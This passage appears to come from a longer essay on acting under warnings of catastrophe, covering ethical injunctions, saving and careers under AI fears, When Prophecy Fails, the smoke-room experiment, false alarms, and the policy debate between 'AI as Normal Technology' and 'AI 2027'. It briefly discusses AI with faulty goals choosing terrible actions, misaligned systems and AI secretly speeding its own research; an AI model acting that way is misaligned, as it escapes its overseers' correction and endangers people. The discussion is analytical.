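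Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky discussed things people shouldn't do even if they seem right. He imagined an AI system whose programmers haven't finished giving it its goals. If it decides to do something terrible, the most likely explanation is that its goals are faulty, so he wanted it to shut down automatically, without another chance to calculate whether the action is right. Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* offers a simpler example for people: they shouldn't rob banks even if they plan to give the money to a good cause. A rule like this protects against "your own cleverness".

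A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can object that such rules matter only because of what they achieve. If breaking one would kill one person and save five, keeping it means four more deaths. Philosophers often illustrate this with a runaway train that someone can stop only by pushing an innocent person in front of it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a dodge to reply that no human could be as certain of the facts as the story requires, because people do have to make choices of this sort. Having any legal system, for instance, means accepting that some innocent people will be imprisoned in order to catch the guilty.

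He replied that consequentialists should want these rules, because people who know they often misjudge such cases will get better results by ruling out some actions in advance than by judging each case as it comes. He would not apply the same rules to a society of well-calibrated AI systems, since he thought a well-designed system would have no built-in tendency to become corrupt. But AI systems can have other faults, including ones they get from the people who build them. One reader pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed the idea extensively, often by comparing humans with angels or perfectly rational agents.

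If only one of the 51 convinced people is right, letting them all act gives better results only if that person does more than 50 times as much good as each of the others does harm. Higher stakes don't settle this, because someone who is wrong about how to save humanity may endanger it. The reply does allow exceptions when the harm is small and repairable. For example, it is fine to break down a neighbour's door if she may have had a stroke, even if most neighbours in such cases turn out to be asleep.

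Breaking a rule can also seem worthwhile only because other people expect everyone to keep it. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* describes someone who tells a priest that he is planning a murder. The priest could save a life by reporting him, but the man confessed only because he expected priests to keep secrets. If priests made exceptions, people planning murders wouldn't confess to them. Similarly, a charity director who wants to divert donations to a cause she thinks is more important has that money only because donors trust her to spend it as she promised.

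The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism. Within days of the collapse, several people in the movement linked to Yudkowsky's essay, including one who wrote in the title of a post that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable. It is hard to know how much altruism motivated Bankman-Fried, but his customers needed the same protection from fraud whatever his motive.

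Yudkowsky notes that people with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. He imagines minds that overestimate how much they harm others whenever they benefit themselves. Without a rule that lets them benefit themselves, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Some people who fear a catastrophe come fairly close to this. They feel guilty about sleeping, saving money or seeing friends, so they need rules that protect those things.

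### Money, work and health

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that if people build human-level AI reasonably soon, it is very likely to wipe out everything of value. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he still tells people who share this fear to live a mostly normal life. A normal future is still possible, and people who haven't prepared for one will worry about that too. Living as though there were no tomorrow may be fun for a month, but it soon feels empty. People also find it harder to admit a mistake when doing so would mean facing ruin. Those who have stayed healthy and solvent can do more if they later get a real chance to help.

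Mowshowitz advises them to save most of what they would have saved anyway. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that money will be useless to her by the time she retires. Each dollar she saves is worth 70% as much to her on average, which is a reason to save somewhat less but hardly to stop. If she lives in the United States and needs the money early, she can usually withdraw it from her retirement account by paying income tax and a 10% penalty. Mowshowitz also repeats a story, without giving a source, that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long. If it is true, many of them must have needed the money after all.

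In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman writes that if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, he thinks it won't matter much how he saved or raised his children. He therefore plans his personal life mainly for a world in which AI changes things only about as much as the internet did. Mowshowitz thinks savings could also be very important in some of the stranger futures, which is another reason to have them.

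Debt is more dangerous, because borrowers still have to repay it if the world survives. Mowshowitz asks people who want to borrow until 2033 what they will do if the world hasn't ended by then. He makes an exception for mortgages, which can be a cheap way to borrow. A good rule is to keep saving and never take on a debt that one couldn't repay if the alarm proved false.

A person can believe her own warnings of disaster and still save money. If she sees a 20% chance of disaster in the next twenty years, she also sees an 80% chance that she will need her money. Critics sometimes say that people who really believed their own warnings would have spent everything by now, which is a fair point against someone who is certain that the world will end next year. Mowshowitz thinks trying to satisfy these critics is a very bad reason to make choices that can't be undone.

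In 2023 he also saw no reason to abandon a job yet for fear of AI, because earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had been wrong. That evidence is now three years old, so people choosing a career should look at newer figures. He also warned that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more capable, which he thinks increases the danger. Before changing careers because of an alarm, people should therefore check that the new job would be a reasonable choice if the alarm were false, and decide what would convince them that the job is doing harm. If an employer offers a year's leave, taking it is safer than resigning.

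Some people find it hard to make even ordinary decisions when the stakes seem very high. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, wrote in 2020 that people who began to take the danger from AI seriously could become disoriented and lose touch with their usual common sense. For example, a student who decides that his exams no longer matter may also stop cooking and calling his parents, though he never did those things for the sake of his exams.

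In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay on gut feelings, a student named Nathan described how feeling a danger deeply had harmed him. About six months earlier, he had begun to feel, and not just think, that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, lost most of his motivation to work, put off his exams and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He also cared less about helping others and more about saving himself. He examined his beliefs about AI more closely, but he thought this benefit was small and that he had become worse at forming true beliefs overall.

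This is one person's experience, and Nathan gives reasons why others might cope better. He had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He also had a history of obsessive rumination and was dealing with other difficulties at the time. Another commenter knew of more people whose mental health had suffered from pessimism about AI, but nobody in the discussion could say how common this was. Carlsmith replied that how to handle gut feelings in practice is a separate question from whether they match the evidence.

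People can act on a probability without feeling afraid, just as drivers wear seat belts without picturing a crash. Someone who feels worse when she tries to picture a danger vividly can stop and still take sensible precautions. If she has slept badly or been unable to work for two weeks, she should see a doctor, take a break from reading about the danger, and put off large decisions.

Mowshowitz suggests that anyone thinking of buying a house should consider how hard it would be to undo the purchase. The same test is useful before quitting a job, leaving university or moving abroad. A person can write down how they would return to their present life if the claim turned out to be false, wait a month unless there is a real deadline, and discuss the plan with someone who doubts the claim.

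Having children is harder to judge this way, because waiting too long is also irreversible. Mowshowitz tells worried people that having children still makes sense, since a short life is better than none and children give their parents something to protect. Some people who share his fears decide against it because they can't accept the risk that their child would die young.

### What happened when the flood didn't come

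The best-known study of people who took steps they couldn't easily undo is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her most important followers, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings.

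The three psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers. According to their book, when no saucers or flood came, committed members who had one another's support kept their faith and began trying much harder to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people try to reduce the discomfort they feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions.

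In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's followers had been looking for converts for months before the predicted date. They wrote to magazines, planned a book, and pressed a group of visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up. She went on to teach new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction.

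The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual figure called Brother Henry, and he played along. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence. He then went outside and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead told him, "I've cut every bridge," and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back into the house and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote down a new message, saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

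Kelly may overstate his case. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, and that Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly acknowledges that they went on believing in extraterrestrials, but distinguishes this from believing in the flood. He found no record that Charles Laughead or his wife formally gave up the prophecy.

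Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws damage the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks. But *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that a large 2024 replication found no evidence for one of the theory's core effects, in which people who agree to argue for a view they don't hold move towards believing it.

Most other failed prophecies don't fit the book's account either. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that didn't start seeking more converts, and a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses also did less to win converts after their predictions failed.

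This evidence suggests that people who have given up a great deal for a prediction can still abandon it quickly. Keeping a way back is still worthwhile because it limits what they lose if they are wrong. By Christmas 1954, Laughead had no job, and a court had taken custody of his youngest daughter after people accused him of insanity. Giving up his belief in the flood that night would not have given him back his job.

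## Warning others and responding to warnings

After the flying saucers failed to come in 1954, Dorothy Martin cheered up when Riecken told the group he no longer had doubts. People also look to those around them to judge ordinary dangers, and a well-known experiment measured how strongly others can influence that judgment.

### The smoke-filled room

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited male Columbia University students to an interview about life at a city university. While each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, whitish smoke, actually fine titanium dioxide powder, began to puff through a small vent in the wall and kept coming until it was hard to see. The experimenters stopped the test if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it.

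| Who was in the room | Number of tests | Tests in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Three students, none of whom knew about the smoke | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Three people should be more likely to raise the alarm than one. If each student in a group had behaved like the students who were alone, all three would have failed to report the smoke in only 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of the groups, and someone would have reported it in the other 98%. The samples were small, but the gap between this expected rate and the observed one is too large to be due to chance.

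The students who stayed coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their questionnaires. Afterwards they said they had decided there wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all of them denied that the other people in the room had influenced them.

They may have been afraid of looking foolish, or they may have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. But people's calm in a group is poor evidence of safety. Suppose people in a group sit still 90% of the time when there is a fire and 100% of the time when there isn't. Their sitting still then has a Bayes factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of there being no fire.

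Some popular retellings change details of the experiment. In Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy*, the smoke comes from under a door. He later described the tests with lone students and with actors as "subsequent manipulations", though all three conditions belonged to the same experiment. The blogger Jacob Falkovich wrote in 2020 that people would sit in the smoke for 20 minutes, but the original test ended after six, and some of the silent students might have got up if it had gone on longer.

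Groups seem to do better when the danger is obvious. *The unresponsive bystander* (2005) tested whether people would help a stranger in trouble. According to The Psychologist, participants thought they were watching live video of a man and a woman meeting in the next room. The man, who was huge in some versions and scrawny in others, became violent. People who were alone helped more often than people who had company when the danger looked low, but company made little difference when it looked high. The researchers had expected this, partly because people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly. The danger is much less obvious when someone claims that this century will decide the future.

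### Waiting for permission in February 2020

Falkovich used the smoke experiment to explain why so few people were preparing for Covid-19. On 27 February 2020, he wrote that the virus might make his readers ill or kill their relatives, but that the worst thing that could happen was to be seen doing something about it before they had permission. He was joking about the ranking, but he did think that people were afraid of looking foolish. He argued that journalists would rather miss the story of the decade than publish something alarmist, and that traders would rather miss a fortune than look odd. So he gave his readers permission to prepare, telling them that he had already risked his own reputation and that about $100 would buy a month's dried food and disinfectant wipes.

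This was good advice, because $100 is little to pay for protection against even a 10% chance of a bad pandemic. Falkovich's explanation that embarrassment stopped people from preparing is less certain. Many people who did nothing weren't embarrassed, but assumed that a serious danger would have made share prices fall. Falkovich himself had trusted the markets in the same way for years. People who wait because they think others know more need better evidence, while company is what helps those who are embarrassed to act alone.

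People find it much easier to disagree with a group when they have company. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. When just one actor gave the right answer, people went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Falkovich belonged to an online community whose members were already buying supplies, so speaking up took less courage than it would have for someone whose friends were all laughing at the idea.

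A later reviewer checked whether Falkovich had really been early by comparing his post with coverage in the *New York Times*. On 2 February the paper reported that the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic, but that was one of about 85 articles on the subject that week, most about individual patients, cruise passengers and cancelled events. By late February it was reporting that the virus was in the United States to stay and explaining how to protect a family. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich was roughly as early as the press, and that his post was valuable because it told a particular group of people what to do.

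He did better against the markets. He sold 10% of his shares after an online discussion on 17 February. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, peaked on 19 February and fell by about a third over the next five weeks. If he bought back at the lowest point, he saved a little over 3% of what his shares had been worth. This was one successful bet, and we would probably never have heard about it if it had failed.

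### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Yudkowsky generalized from the smoke experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who stay put when they see smoke will leave the building when they hear an alarm. He thought they leave because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

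Yudkowsky then argued that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Whatever an AI system achieves, someone can plausibly say that the task was easier than people had thought, and this was often true. He thinks that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI.

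Yudkowsky expected experts to be little help in judging how close AGI is. According to him, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. A researcher who judges by how hard her own work feels will always think AGI is distant, because laboratories pay her to do what is still hard. Better tools soon make the same work easy. He informally estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years before.

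He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a computer has to work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held for the two years, but it told us little about the year after, since the best systems were scoring about 90% by the end of 2019.

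Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which the wording greatly changed the answer. Researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, but others in the same survey gave 44 years until machines could do every task. He took this as a sign that they were guessing. Readers of the essay pointed out another likely cause. The first group had just given dates for a series of particular jobs, and may have placed "all occupations" well after the last of them to be consistent.

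In the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, Yudkowsky says people can either act without an alarm or fail to act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

One reader showed that a lack of warning needn't be anyone's fault. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and just before the last roll she should still expect to need 20 more. If AGI depends on a discovery with the same chance of arriving each year, even a perfect forecaster will be surprised, but she can still state the yearly chance and prepare for it. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't establish how large the probability is now.

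In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replied that even fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people accompanied by actors stayed seated even though an alarm also rang. In another, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Grace also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she isn't sure how well the evidence supports this.

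She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. In a school or office, somebody in authority has already decided that everyone must leave when an alarm sounds. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement, so they can get up and look around without seeming timid. All of these can help a little at a time, without a single moment when everybody becomes convinced.

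According to Grace, people have usually responded to dangers in this gradual way. Scientists were worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them and led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with a few people and grew despite opposition until researchers held a conference on it. She can't think of a clear fire alarm in either case.

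Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too relaxed, and asks readers to correct for it. To test this idea, she lists subjects that shame may be keeping people calm about, including soil loss, spiders, and a conspiracy theory about politicians who drink children's blood. Shame evidently suppresses silly fears as well as sensible ones, so people who learn to ignore it still have to judge each claim on the evidence.

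I find Grace more convincing about how concern spreads. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No single technical advance had persuaded them all, but each signature made the next less embarrassing. Yudkowsky was right, though, that the signs would remain open to dispute. He had listed an AI that seemed smart in conversation among the signs sceptics would accept only once AGI had arrived. A reader later wrote that ChatGPT seemed smart to him in conversation, and asked whether it was an AGI or his perception was wrong.

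Grace also suggests writing cautious rules long before an emergency. Someone who drafts an evacuation plan then doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow it can say they are only obeying the rules. It also helps to give people another reason to take the precaution. For example, a host during an epidemic can put the drinks outside so that nervous guests feel free to leave a crowded room.

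### What false alarms cost

People who hesitate to give a warning often fear that if it proves false, nobody will listen next time. American tornado warnings are a good test of whether this happens, because roughly three in four are false alarms and the rate differs from place to place.

In a 2009 study of tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29% more deaths. Fewer false alarms might therefore save lives, but the weather service can reduce them only by issuing fewer warnings or by forecasting better.

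Issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms may leave people less protected. Suppose 10 of every 100 storms produce a tornado. One office warns about 40 storms, including all 10 that produce tornadoes, so 75% of its warnings are false. A stricter office warns about only 12 storms, including 6 that produce tornadoes, so half its warnings are false. If people take shelter after 60% of the first office's warnings and 80% of the second's, an average person shelters from 10 × 60% = 6 tornadoes under the first and 6 × 80% = 4.8 under the second. The first office protects people more unless they ignore more than about half of its warnings.

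The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions in experiments published in 2015. Participants decided night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and lost much more if they didn't and the roads froze. A computer advised them, and its rate of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Very low rates were probably harmful because advice that rarely gives false alarms tends to miss some real frosts. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

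Studies of real warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked people on the coast of South Carolina about two hurricanes in 1996 that both led to evacuation orders but struck elsewhere. The first false alarm had little influence on how people responded to the second hurricane. JungKyu Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that the rate of false tornado alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Many residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But a 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action where false alarms were more common.

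Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which may depend on local differences they couldn't measure, while the surveys rely on what people say they did or would do. Overall, false alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Weather offices also issue thousands of warnings, so people can see that they are often right. Someone who predicts a catastrophe this century may get only one chance, and nobody can check the prediction for decades. If he says disaster is certain and nothing happens, he damages trust in everyone who warns about the same danger. Giving it a 10% chance instead would tell people honestly how likely a false alarm is, and one quiet year wouldn't prove him wrong.

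### Who panics

Officials sometimes keep a danger quiet because they think the public will panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began studying panic in the 1950s and found that people in disasters rarely panic, in the sense of fleeing with no thought for anyone else. On 11 September 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors where the aircraft hit the World Trade Center got out. Most walked down the stairs calmly, and many helped strangers.

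Delay is often the greater danger. When a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, a young busboy named Walter Bailey went on stage during a comedy act, pointed out the exits and told the audience to leave. Many did, and he probably saved hundreds of lives, but some stayed in their seats because they thought he was part of the show. The fire killed 165 people.

Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime tested different warnings in an underground station in Newcastle and published the results in 1991. When only an alarm bell rang, passengers took more than eight minutes to start leaving. When staff also used loudspeakers to say truthfully what was wrong and where to go, passengers started leaving within about a minute and a half, and nobody panicked.

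The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that "elite panic", meaning panic among the people in charge, is at least as likely as panic among the public. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists repeated rumours of widespread murder and rape among the people stranded there, most of which proved false or impossible to confirm. The mayor, afraid of how the public would behave, ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors who needed rescue and go after looters.

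But a warning can do harm even when everyone who hears it behaves sensibly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank heard that it was in trouble and tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Each had good reason to hurry, but together they made the bank fail. Someone with a large audience should recommend steps that still work if everybody takes them, such as buying a few extra tins of food each week.

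### A viral warning about AI

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing software, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which went viral. He compared the moment with February 2020, when most people didn't yet see what the coronavirus would do to their lives. He described building whole apps by giving an AI system a few sentences of instructions, and wrote that a remarkably small number of people were shaping the future.

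Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, replied in Fortune that this was the one thing Shumer got right. Both work with the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation of new technology. They agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but objected to the suggestion that people should assume their jobs will soon disappear, their savings are at risk, and this may be their last chance to control their own future.

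They also accused Shumer of contradicting himself, because if anyone can build an app with a few sentences, AI gives power to everybody, not just a few laboratories. Their example was a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness, find experts and get him life-saving treatment. But this doesn't refute Shumer, because millions of people can benefit from a tool while a few companies decide what it will be able to do next year.

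Their complaint about the comparison with Covid-19 is stronger. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone, and they replied that a writer who opens with a pandemic that killed millions must know it will frighten people. The comparison is also weak as evidence. February 2020 comes to mind because that alarm proved true, but a writer could as easily have chosen one of the many that didn't. People in 2020 could also count infections, see them doubling, and know a serious outbreak would reach them within weeks if it came. AI's spread through the economy depends on employers, laws and costs, which are much harder to measure.

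Chilson and Frazier give little evidence for their own claim that messages like Shumer's do harm by making people defensive and pushing legislators to restrict AI. They wanted him to promote a legal "right to compute", tax credits for training workers in AI, and school choice. Someone could share all of these political aims and still think that many jobs are in danger.

Shumer has a commercial interest too, since people who fear being left behind may buy AI products, so his enthusiasm is weaker evidence. His record is another reason for caution. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a language model he called the best open model in the world, then apologised when independent testers couldn't reproduce its scores. But his critics agree with him about what AI can already do, and readers can check that part themselves by giving an AI system a real task from their own jobs.

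The forecast about jobs takes longer to test. Six months before the essay, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that overall employment was still growing, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The warning was wrong for most workers if "soon" means within a few months, but it is far too early to say if it means within five years. A young programmer has more reason to prepare than a 50-year-old plumber, so a warning is of little use to either if it gives both the same sense of urgency.

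### What to put in a warning

A person who hears a warning needs to know how likely the danger is, when it might arrive, what to do, and what would show that it has passed. The likelihood should be given as a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. A rough range such as "5 to 20%" is better than a phrase that each reader can interpret differently, and it lets people weigh the danger against what they would give up by acting on the warning.

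A probability also needs a time range. A 20% chance of a disaster by next summer calls for immediate preparation. The same 20% spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3% a year, which is a reason to start research and build up reserves, but not much of a reason to leave university.

A warning should recommend an action that is specific enough to carry out and that matches the probability. In his 1976 memo about swine flu, for example, David Sencer could have put the chance of a pandemic by the following winter at between 2 and 20%, and asked the government to order the vaccine at once but begin injections only if the virus started to spread somewhere else. He could have added that the vaccine would stay in storage if nobody found another outbreak by an agreed date.

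People who issue warnings often don't say how they would withdraw them, perhaps because doing so seems to weaken the warning. On 13 January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones across the state an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Officials knew within minutes that the alert was false, but they had no correction ready, and it took them 38 minutes to send one to the same phones. Someone who warns about the next ten years should also prepare a correction in advance. They can name the results that would make them halve their estimate, and promise to publish the new figure as prominently as the old one.

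Someone who receives a vague warning can ask the sender for the missing details. If a friend writes that everything is about to change, the recipient can ask what he expects to happen by next December, how likely he thinks it is, and what he has done about it himself. If he has only forwarded someone else's message, she can try to find out who first wrote it. While she waits for an answer, she can tell someone else about the warning, as the lone students at Columbia did when they saw smoke.

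## Deciding together when people disagree

People can make up their own minds about a warning, but their country has to make one law for all of them, including those who think the warning is nonsense and those who think it is too mild.

People don't need to agree on a probability before they act together. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure is worthwhile to anyone who thinks the probability of disaster is higher than the measure's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose half a town thinks the dam upstream has a 2% chance of failing in the next ten years, and the other half thinks the chance is 30%. Sirens that cost 0.5% of the loss they would prevent are worth buying on either view, so the town can install them without settling the disagreement. Moving every house to higher ground, at 15% of the loss, makes sense only to the more worried half. Draining the reservoir would divide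 the town even more, because it would protect people if the dam is weak but leave them short of water in a drought. Draining half of it might be the worst choice, if the remaining water could still flood the town but wouldn't last the summer.

Three approaches dominated the argument about AI in 2025 and 2026.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs if that is wrong | What would count against it |
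|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience: get better at absorbing shocks | Change comes slowly enough for people to notice harm and adapt | Dangerous systems spread before anyone can control them | AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable |
| Conditional commitments: agree now what to do if AI crosses a stated threshold | People will recognise the threshold, and companies will keep expensive promises | AI crosses the threshold and nobody stops | Companies weaken their promises as the threshold gets closer |
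| Deliberate slowing: give safety work time to catch up | The extra time makes AI safer, and careless rivals don't overtake | Medicines and other benefits arrive later, and a less careful developer may lead | Safety research gains little from the delay, or rivals catch up |

### Preparing for shocks

The fullest case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will be like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Engineers may invent a new AI method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory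 owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing drastic measures on probabilities that nobody can justify. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate from the cards, but AI catastrophe has no useful past cases and no precise model. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and a restriction might make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

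Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. Governments can protect institutions such as the free press, hire technical experts, fund research on risks, and set up early warning systems. The two would also encourage competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but cautiously recommend it for now and ask governments to be ready to change course.

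"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, its term for using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If thousands of products then depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most eager users set the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided whether they should. This conflicts less than it seems to with a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who checks one treatment plan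 a week counts as a user but adds little to the share of working hours.

The reply also has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on doctors. AI companies can use each new model in their own research almost as soon as they build it. If that speeds up progress enough, slow adoption in hospitals and factories won't protect anyone.

Alexander and his colleagues accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of a double standard on probabilities. The pair treat nuclear war as a risk that analysts can quantify, yet a quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. They also worry that AI will erode social trust, which nobody can model precisely either. And they favour rules against discrimination by AI, even though these limit freedom on grounds that some people reject.

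Alexander is right, as in his reply to Cowen, that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a danger. But that doesn't answer the worry that restrictions might backfire. Alexander and his colleagues say that regulating large companies, or agreeing a treaty with China, involves fewer trade-offs than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. They also doubt that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to a shock, since sanctions are easier to enforce through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is probably true, but when there are only a few large banks, the failure of one also does more damage.

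### What both groups signed

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. But that September, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explained why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended the workshop, brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November.

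Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the three *AI 2027* authors that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. Both groups also agree that if companies deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, because they think AI will need long experience in the real world to get that far.

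Both groups endorsed these measures:

- Governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Researchers should work on aligning AI with human values, and everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned in the meantime.
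- Nobody should give today's AI independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for any company that makes rapid progress in secret by using AI to improve AI.

In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. If that doesn't happen, it will be weaker evidence against the other side. Suppose the *AI 2027* group gives strong AGI a 60% chance in that time, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it almost none. Ten years without it would then be only about 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) as probable on Narayanan and Kapoor's view as on the *AI 2027* group's. Both sides can get better evidence sooner by watching whether AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if it does, they are more likely to be wrong.

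### Promises under competition

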